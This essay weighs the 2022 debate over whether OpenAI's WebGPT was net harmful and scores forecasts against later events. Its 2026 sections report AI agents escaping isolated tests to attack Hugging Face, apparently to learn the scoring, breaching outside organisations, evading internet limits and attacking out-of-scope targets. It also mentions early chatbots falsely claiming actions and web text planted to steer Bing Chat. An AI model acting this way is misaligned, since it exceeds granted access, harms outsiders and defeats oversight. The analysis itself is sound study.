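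One commenter on Hilton's post used an analogy to explain why people who already worry about safety can be hard to convince. A pupil complains that the school is planning a trip on which everyone will jump off a skyscraper, and an administrator says not to worry, because they'll all be wearing hard hats. The commenter conceded that this overstates how obvious the danger from AI is. But it is generally easier to convince someone that a problem exists than to talk them out of a bad solution, and the WebGPT team had already thought about the risk and had an answer to it.

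Christiano's 2023 post suggests which arguments might have persuaded him. Arguments about acceleration were unlikely to. He compared avoiding RLHF to slow AI down with lobbying to keep taxes painful so that the public would oppose new ones. He took more seriously the claim that training AI on human judgements cannot work at all, and said that, if true, it would be a pretty powerful argument against RLHF, largely because most of the benefits would not be real. He disagreed with the claim because the predicted failures mostly begin at some unknown point beyond human ability, and because nobody had shown that RLHF couldn't be fundamentally improved. He also thought that the existing arguments for deceptive alignment made it plausible but couldn't justify a probability of 90% rather than 50%.

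The difference between those two numbers could have decided the matter. In the version of the worked example that passed, the project lowered extinction risk by 5 in 100,000 and raised it by 4.1 in 100,000. Suppose the benefit assumes a 50% chance of deceptive alignment, and the lesson is worthless if deceptive alignment happens. Raising that chance to 90% cuts the benefit to 1 in 100,000, so the project now adds a net 3.1 in 100,000 to extinction risk, or about 250,000 deaths in expectation. Critics of WebGPT might have done better to dispute its safety benefit than to warn about investors.

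It also matters who makes the argument. One commenter had heard that somebody had to explain to a very senior person at OpenAI the problem of inner alignment, which is whether a trained model adopts the goal it was trained for. Another commenter, who thought they knew who this was, said the person now accepted the problem and was worried about it, or at least claimed to. The second commenter wondered whether people at the laboratories just needed to hear the arguments from someone they would listen to. This is gossip about one person's beliefs, and it doesn't show that any project changed as a result.

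Critics also need to know the reasoning they are arguing against. A third commenter complained that OpenAI's alignment plan uses the phrase "we believe" four times, and that nobody from the company had publicly explained the reasons for those beliefs. If OpenAI had published its argument for WebGPT's safety before training the model, an outsider might have found the weak step in time to stop the project.

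### What stopped work at laboratories in 2026

AI companies have halted or cancelled a lot of work since then, particularly in August and September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes restrictions on GPT-6 Astra, the company's newest model at the time, and a hold on its largest planned training run. Anthropic described its pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The table sorts the cases by their apparent main trigger.

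| Case | What stopped | Main trigger | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 7 August | Internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls | Assessment: the company could not rule out a "Critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks | A limited release began on 3 September |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and the start of its largest planned run | Incident: its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July | The largest run restarted on 28 August |
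| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Outside cyber evaluations, and higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Incident: its models had breached three organisations during tests | The company described changes to its security and alignment work |
| OpenAI, late September | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Incident: an agent got around limits on its internet access | The company said it would resume training only with additional safeguards it trusted |
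| OpenAI, reported 28 September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Test result: the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | OpenAI shelved the release |

The categories overlap. OpenAI's assessment of Astra came soon after the attack on Hugging Face, which probably made everyone at the company more cautious. The Press Trust of India attributed OpenAI's late-September pause to the agent that got around its internet limits, whereas the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. If the Associated Press was right, fear of the government's reaction may have played a part.

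Neither argument nor outside pressure was the main trigger in any of the five cases. The best-known argument for slowing down that autumn was *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that Dario Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, published on 12 September. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. These promises did not themselves stop a project, though they are significant and the evaluators might later find reasons to stop one.

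This fits Hilton's 2022 comment that he expected OpenAI's leaders to give experiments more weight than Wentworth did. Another commenter in that discussion thought evidence of RLHF failing might be useful because it could convince people who weren't moved by arguments that RLHF would fail.

WebGPT's developers got no such evidence from the project, because the harm that Habryka feared most would have happened at other companies over several years. One of Hilton's critics pointed out that if some dangers produce no experimental evidence until it's too late, it makes no difference how much weight a company gives to experiments. A company can only use arguments to assess such dangers in time.

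The 2026 cases probably make argument look less effective than it is. When a researcher persuades a colleague to drop an idea, the decision is rarely publicized, so outsiders would hear mainly about projects stopped by incidents even if arguments stopped many more. Christiano's guess about WebGPT involved this kind of unpublicized decision, since he expected the team to drop the project after reaching a different conclusion.

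Arguments can also work by settling, before a test is run, what a developer must do about the result. OpenAI already had a written rule that a model at the Critical level needed adequate safeguards during development, so it had decided in advance what the finding about Astra would require. Somebody had to argue for that rule when no model was close to the threshold and no launch depended on the answer.

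### Changing a project instead of stopping it

A good argument might more easily have changed WebGPT than stopped it. An ethics review tried at Stanford University provides some evidence on this. Researchers who want a grant from the university's main AI funding programme must describe how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. A panel of academics from different fields responds, and the researchers receive no money until they complete the process.

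Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review*, evaluated the review's first year, which covered 41 proposals. Of the researchers they surveyed, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. The evaluation describes changes to projects but no refusals by the panel.

The 58% figure is self-reported, and the researchers may have been polite. "Influenced" could mean anything from a new paragraph in the proposal to a different experiment, and there was no comparison group to show what they would have changed anyway. The panel mostly considered harms such as unfair treatment of particular groups, which a team can often reduce without giving up its main idea. Acceleration is harder to remove by changing the design, because a more impressive system attracts more imitators almost by definition.

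But WebGPT had a plausible alternative, which was to study references using a saved collection of web pages. In the earlier example, where each year of acceleration adds 1% to extinction risk, live browsing raised the risk by 3.2 in 100,000 and the saved pages lowered it by 1.6 in 100,000. Cancelling the project would therefore prevent about 260,000 deaths in expectation, while switching to saved pages would prevent about 380,000. The researchers would still learn most of what they hoped to, so it should also have been easier to persuade them to switch than to cancel.

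An argument had changed the design of an earlier RLHF project at OpenAI, though in the opposite direction. When Christiano started there in 2017, he considered using program-generated feedback to test whether a model could learn from a practical amount of feedback. Amodei, then his manager, convinced him that going straight to human feedback would be more compelling. That was a reasonable way to interest other researchers in the method. The exchange also shows that people at OpenAI could change a safety project by talking about it, and that they wanted the result to impress others.

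A reviewer who wanted a less impressive WebGPT would have had to argue against the team's wish for an impressive one, and controlling something the team needed would have helped. Stanford's panel, for example, could hold up a grant. Habryka and Wentworth had no such power over OpenAI, which had already trained WebGPT and published the paper by the time they made their case in the comments.

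## What happened after WebGPT and how the forecasts fared

Later events can show which forecasts were accurate, though a critic may have been right by luck. They can't show whether the decision to train WebGPT was sensible in 2021.

Most of the forecasts were also made after the decision. Habryka and Christiano argued about WebGPT in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Habryka therefore deserves credit for seeing where browsing models would lead, but his arguments from that month aren't evidence of what the team should have known a year earlier.

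### From WebGPT to ChatGPT

Schulman is the best source on whether ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, because he worked on both. Kara Manke, writing for the University of California, credits him with leading the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT. In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in 2024 to describe the steps that led to ChatGPT.

Schulman replied that question answering "really wants to be in a chat", since people want to ask follow-up questions and the model sometimes needs to ask what they meant. He said it was clear after the first version of WebGPT that the next one should be conversational. The team spent most of 2022 building a chat assistant on GPT-3.5, which had finished training early that year.

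ChatGPT kept little of WebGPT's browsing. The assistant could browse at first, but the team later put less emphasis on browsing because the model already knew so much that browsing wasn't the most interesting thing about it. ChatGPT also drew heavily on OpenAI's instruction-following models. When GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, people at OpenAI were so excited by versions trained to follow instructions that they forgot about chat for a while. The team eventually mixed the instruction data with the chat data.

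Schulman doubted that ChatGPT was far ahead of the alternatives. OpenAI had released another instruction-following model shortly before, and he thought it would have come "decently close" with a chat wrapper, although it was less accurate about facts and its own limits. Google had already described two chatbots, Meena and LaMDA, but he thought they were better suited to entertainment than to work.

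For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Will Douglas Heaven (2023) interviewed Schulman and three colleagues. One colleague, Liam Fedus, said that ChatGPT started from the same language model as InstructGPT and used a similar training method. The team had added some conversational data, which turned out to help a lot. Nobody mentions WebGPT in the published interview, though Heaven edited it for length. Schulman also didn't mention a chat successor when he discussed WebGPT in 2022 with Robin Chauhan, who hosts a reinforcement learning podcast. But ChatGPT wasn't public yet, so he had a good reason not to mention it.

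WebGPT probably led OpenAI to build a conversational assistant somewhat sooner. The link is fairly strong for the chat format but weak for web browsing, the part Habryka objected to.

### From reading pages to filling in forms

In the 2022 interview, Schulman said WebGPT had explored whether a language model could become "a kind of agent", meaning a system that carries out a series of actions, and how to make its answers more truthful. By his account, the team had intended both the work on truthfulness, which was Hilton's main argument for the project, and the work on agents, which was Habryka's main objection to it.

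The idea of an agent that uses the web is much older than WebGPT. In its early days, OpenAI tried to get models to do tasks in a browser from images of the screen, in a project called World of Bits. The project didn't work well, and OpenAI abandoned it for a few years. The team returned to the idea once it had language models good enough to work from the text of web pages. They started with trivia questions, where web search improved the model's accuracy fairly easily.

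This supports Christiano's view that when a technology arrives depends on basic conditions. The idea existed before the models it needed, and the first results came quickly once those models were available. Another laboratory with a model like GPT-3 could probably have got similar results if it had thought the experiment worth trying.

Companies soon released products that combined chat and search. Microsoft revealed Bing Chat in early 2023, and OpenAI told Heaven that Bing Chat ran on a next-generation model that Microsoft had customised for search. That March, OpenAI announced a browsing plugin for ChatGPT and named WebGPT among the work that had motivated it, alongside systems from DeepMind, Facebook and Google. The plugin could read pages but couldn't submit forms.

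OpenAI dropped that restriction for some of its later agents. Operator, released in January 2025, could click, type and fill in forms on a user's behalf, which was the kind of access that had worried Nakano and colleagues. It worked from images of the screen, an approach World of Bits had tried. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning on browsing tasks to train deep research, a tool that browses for many minutes and writes a report with citations. Habryka's description of WebGPT as roughly reinforcement learning on the internet fits deep research better.

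### The $10 billion dispute

OpenAI's staff did not expect ChatGPT to become so popular. Simon Willison (2023) quotes an account of a betting pool on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but OpenAI's president said it had a million users within five days. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) cites estimates that it reached 100 million in January 2023.

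The WebGPT team can't be blamed for failing to predict this in 2021, since even people who had the finished product in front of them were wrong by a factor of ten. It was easier to predict that the work might lead to a product, because Schulman thought a conversational sequel was the clear next step. A team that had promised to redo its analysis before turning WebGPT into a product would have had to redo it in 2022, when it could still have changed or delayed ChatGPT.

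Habryka and Christiano argued about the consequences in early 2023. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities across the industry, because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. This estimate is separate from Microsoft's $10 billion deal with OpenAI. Habryka gave RLHF most of the credit, calling it the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

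Christiano thought the chat format and easy access mattered much more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to ordinary users, whereas it had sold earlier models mainly to software developers. People also hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since 2020, so they were astonished when they tried one. He thought they would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He could see why someone might call ChatGPT's release a very destructive decision, but he didn't think it made sense to count the whole $10 billion as its counterfactual effect.

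ChatGPT's developers mostly support Christiano on this. Schulman told Heaven that ChatGPT differed little from earlier models on standard tests of raw ability but was easier to use. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. InstructGPT had also used RLHF but didn't become famous, so RLHF alone can't explain ChatGPT's fame.

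RLHF may still have been necessary. Christiano expected ordinary training on good conversations to work nearly as well, and he had seen comparisons in which RLHF had a real but modest advantage. Habryka replied that a company also needs to stop its chatbot from saying terrible things, and pointed to Bing Chat, which became hostile towards some of its users. One commenter guessed that Microsoft had trained Bing Chat without RLHF. Someone else thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. None of them knew how Microsoft had trained it.

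Even if Christiano is right about this, it doesn't help him defend WebGPT. If ChatGPT succeeded because of its chat format, and OpenAI adopted that format partly because of WebGPT, then WebGPT contributed more to the consequences than it would have if ChatGPT had succeeded because of RLHF.

### From dollars to weeks

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the money than they first thought. Habryka estimated that the world would invest $200–500 billion in AI in 2023, counting the big technology companies' own spending, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that, and that he hadn't realised how broadly Habryka was defining investment. One commenter guessed that the major companies would spend only about $50 billion, which would make the increase much larger, at 20%.

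Christiano then estimated that cancelling ChatGPT's release would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to 16 weeks. He thought much of the new money would go directly towards artificial general intelligence, and so be perhaps three to five times as harmful as other AI investment. He also worried about having more competitors, and considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the laboratories already in the lead.

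GPT-4 came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT, which gives a rough check on these numbers. If GPT-4 would have caused the same excitement on the same date even without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT brought that excitement forward by 15 weeks. The earlier investment should bring dangerous AI forward by less than that, so Habryka's upper figure would be too high. But GPT-4 might have come out later, or attracted less attention, if ChatGPT hadn't already made people interested.

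None of this is yet an estimate of WebGPT's effect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that ChatGPT's impact depended on WebGPT. WebGPT's expected acceleration through ChatGPT would then be

10% × (1 to 4 weeks) = 0.7 to 2.8 days

on Christiano's estimate, and

10% × (8 to 16 weeks) = 5.6 to 11.2 days

on Habryka's. In the original worked example, the project broke even at 1.8 days. Christiano's range falls on both sides of that, while Habryka's is well above it. The 10% is invented, and on Habryka's estimate a chance of just 2–3% would be enough to make the project fail.

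### The agents that broke out in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks when some of them broke into Hugging Face. METR's independent investigation, published that August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

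Anthropic disclosed later that month that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly. Some of those tests dated back to April. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. The same month, an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India.

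Habryka had expected models to cause trouble before they finished training. The September incident happened during training and the others during tests, and none involved a customer misusing a released product. This is good evidence for his view that laboratories should worry about what models can access before release.

His concern about training also looks more justified than it did in 2022. Christiano had replied that people rewarded WebGPT only for answers they liked. Schulman made a similar point to Patel in 2024, saying RLHF seemed very safe when a model only had to write a message people would approve of. But he said a model using tools over a long series of actions might have an incentive to do "a lot of wacky things" on the way to its final result. If METR was right about why the agents attacked Hugging Face, this is close to what happened.

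The attack on Hugging Face also supports Christiano's warning about relying on isolation, because OpenAI had meant its agents to be isolated and they got out. A test by the UK AI Security Institute offers more direct evidence for his view that more intelligent models are the main danger, because it compared two models. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated targets outside its assignment without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

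Astra was therefore 4.6 times as likely to attack. The two models differ in their training as well as their ability, so capability may not explain the whole gap. The result also doesn't show that access is unimportant, since an agent can't attack a system it can't reach. Suppose a better barrier would stop four out of five of Astra's attacks. Its rate would fall to

29.2% × 20% ≈ 5.8%,

slightly below Sol's rate without the barrier.

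The incidents support both men because capability and access each increase the effect of the other. WebGPT had live access to the web but was too weak to do much with it. The 2026 agents could do much more with any access they had, and some obtained access that nobody had given them. Anthropic's incidents support Habryka more, because better barriers might have prevented them. OpenAI's incidents support Christiano more, although Habryka could fairly answer that a failed barrier is a reason to build a better one.

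### How cheaply early failures taught

Researchers did find some simple problems with little effort by studying weak models, as Hilton had hoped. Schulman recalled that early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called a taxi when they could do neither. The team wrote perhaps about 30 examples in which the model explained its limits, and the training generalized to many abilities that the examples didn't mention.

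Some Bing Chat users also planted text on the web in the hope that the chatbot would find it and change its behaviour. This showed that instructions on strangers' web pages can influence a browsing model, at a time when such a model could do little harm beyond embarrassing Microsoft.

The 2026 failures did more harm, some of it to organisations that had never agreed to take part. The harm was still small compared with a catastrophe, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work afterwards. But years of experience with weaker browsing models had not prevented these failures, and they involved some of the most capable models in the world, whereas Hilton had been talking about weak ones.

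Monitoring was also too slow to support his argument. Hugging Face was attacked on 11–13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. A laboratory can't learn much from a failure it hasn't noticed, and a more dangerous system might do serious harm in a week. Whatever OpenAI had learned by September was also not enough to prevent another escape that month.

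The Hugging Face attack seems to be roughly an example of cheating for reward, because the agents appear to have been interested in the scoring. Christiano had thought this kind of cheating would be instructive and almost harmless, but the attack did more harm than he described. Whether it reduces risk will depend on what the laboratories change because of it.

### Hilton's later note

In his March 2026 note on *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, Hilton warned that many of its claims are out of date and that he no longer holds many of the opinions in it. He added that his views had become somewhat more negative since his May 2024 review.

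The note doesn't mention WebGPT or list the opinions he has dropped, so it isn't evidence that he now regrets the project. It predates the attack on Hugging Face by four months, so it can't have been a response to that. In 2022 he called OpenAI a great place to work to reduce existential risk, and thought the company released models partly to learn about safety. He may have dropped either or both of these opinions.

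In the original post, he guessed that if he had to choose, he would rather OpenAI slow down its capabilities work than speed it up, though he was very unsure.

### The forecasts one by one

The table separates what happened from whether WebGPT caused it.

| Forecast | Who made it | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others would follow OpenAI towards browsing models | Habryka | Microsoft revealed Bing Chat within six months, and browser agents were on sale by 2025 | Right about the direction, but WebGPT's influence is unknown |
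| WebGPT was close to commercial use | Habryka | OpenAI was already building a chat successor, though it played down browsing | Mostly right |
| Web access would add little danger | Christiano and Hilton | WebGPT did no known damage, but agents had breached several outside organisations by 2026 | Right about WebGPT, doubtful for much stronger models |
| Early failures would teach cheaply | Hilton, and partly Christiano | Weak models taught some simple lessons, but serious failures came later and harmed outsiders | Partly right |
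| More capable models would be the main danger | Christiano | Astra attacked out-of-scope targets far more often than Sol in the same kind of test | Supported, but training may explain part of the gap |
| WebGPT would bring dangerous AI closer | Habryka | Investment and competition grew enormously after ChatGPT | Cannot be scored |
| WebGPT would steer the field towards systems that are harder to align | Habryka | Laboratories now train many agents by reinforcement learning | Cannot be scored |
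| WebGPT would set a harmful precedent for web access | Habryka | Laboratories routinely give models access to the web | Cannot be scored |
| A norm against web access could do more harm than good | Christiano | The leading laboratories never adopted one | Cannot be scored |

Rating Habryka's forecast about commercial use "mostly right" is a little generous. He expected browsing to make AI much more profitable, but ChatGPT became famous with hardly any browsing. However, when he wrote, OpenAI had already spent months on a chat assistant that began as WebGPT's sequel, so the project was closer to becoming a product than he could have known as an outsider.

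How well the forecasts about web access fared depends on whether Christiano and Hilton were making a claim about WebGPT or stating a general rule. Christiano's claim that WebGPT's direct harm was close to zero has held up very well. OpenAI's agents got past their restrictions, which fits Hilton's broader argument that only severe restrictions would help much. Anthropic's incidents fit that argument less well, because correctly configured tests might have kept the same models away from real organisations.

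The forecasts that matter most to the expected value can't be scored. Each compares what happened with what would have happened if OpenAI had never trained WebGPT, which no one knows. A former World of Bits researcher might have tried browsing again in 2022, Google might have released LaMDA more widely, or laboratories might have spent another two years improving models that answered from memory. Christiano's suggestion that WebGPT might account for less than 0.1% of OpenAI's risk can't be checked either, because nobody can measure OpenAI's total risk.

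Habryka correctly predicted that browsing assistants would be commercially attractive, but this also weakens part of his case against WebGPT, because other companies had good reasons to build them whether or not OpenAI went first. To show that WebGPT did much harm, he would need evidence that these companies were slow to see the opportunity themselves. There is some evidence that they were, since they were slow to set up RLHF teams before ChatGPT, but Facebook's earlier search chatbot is some evidence against it.
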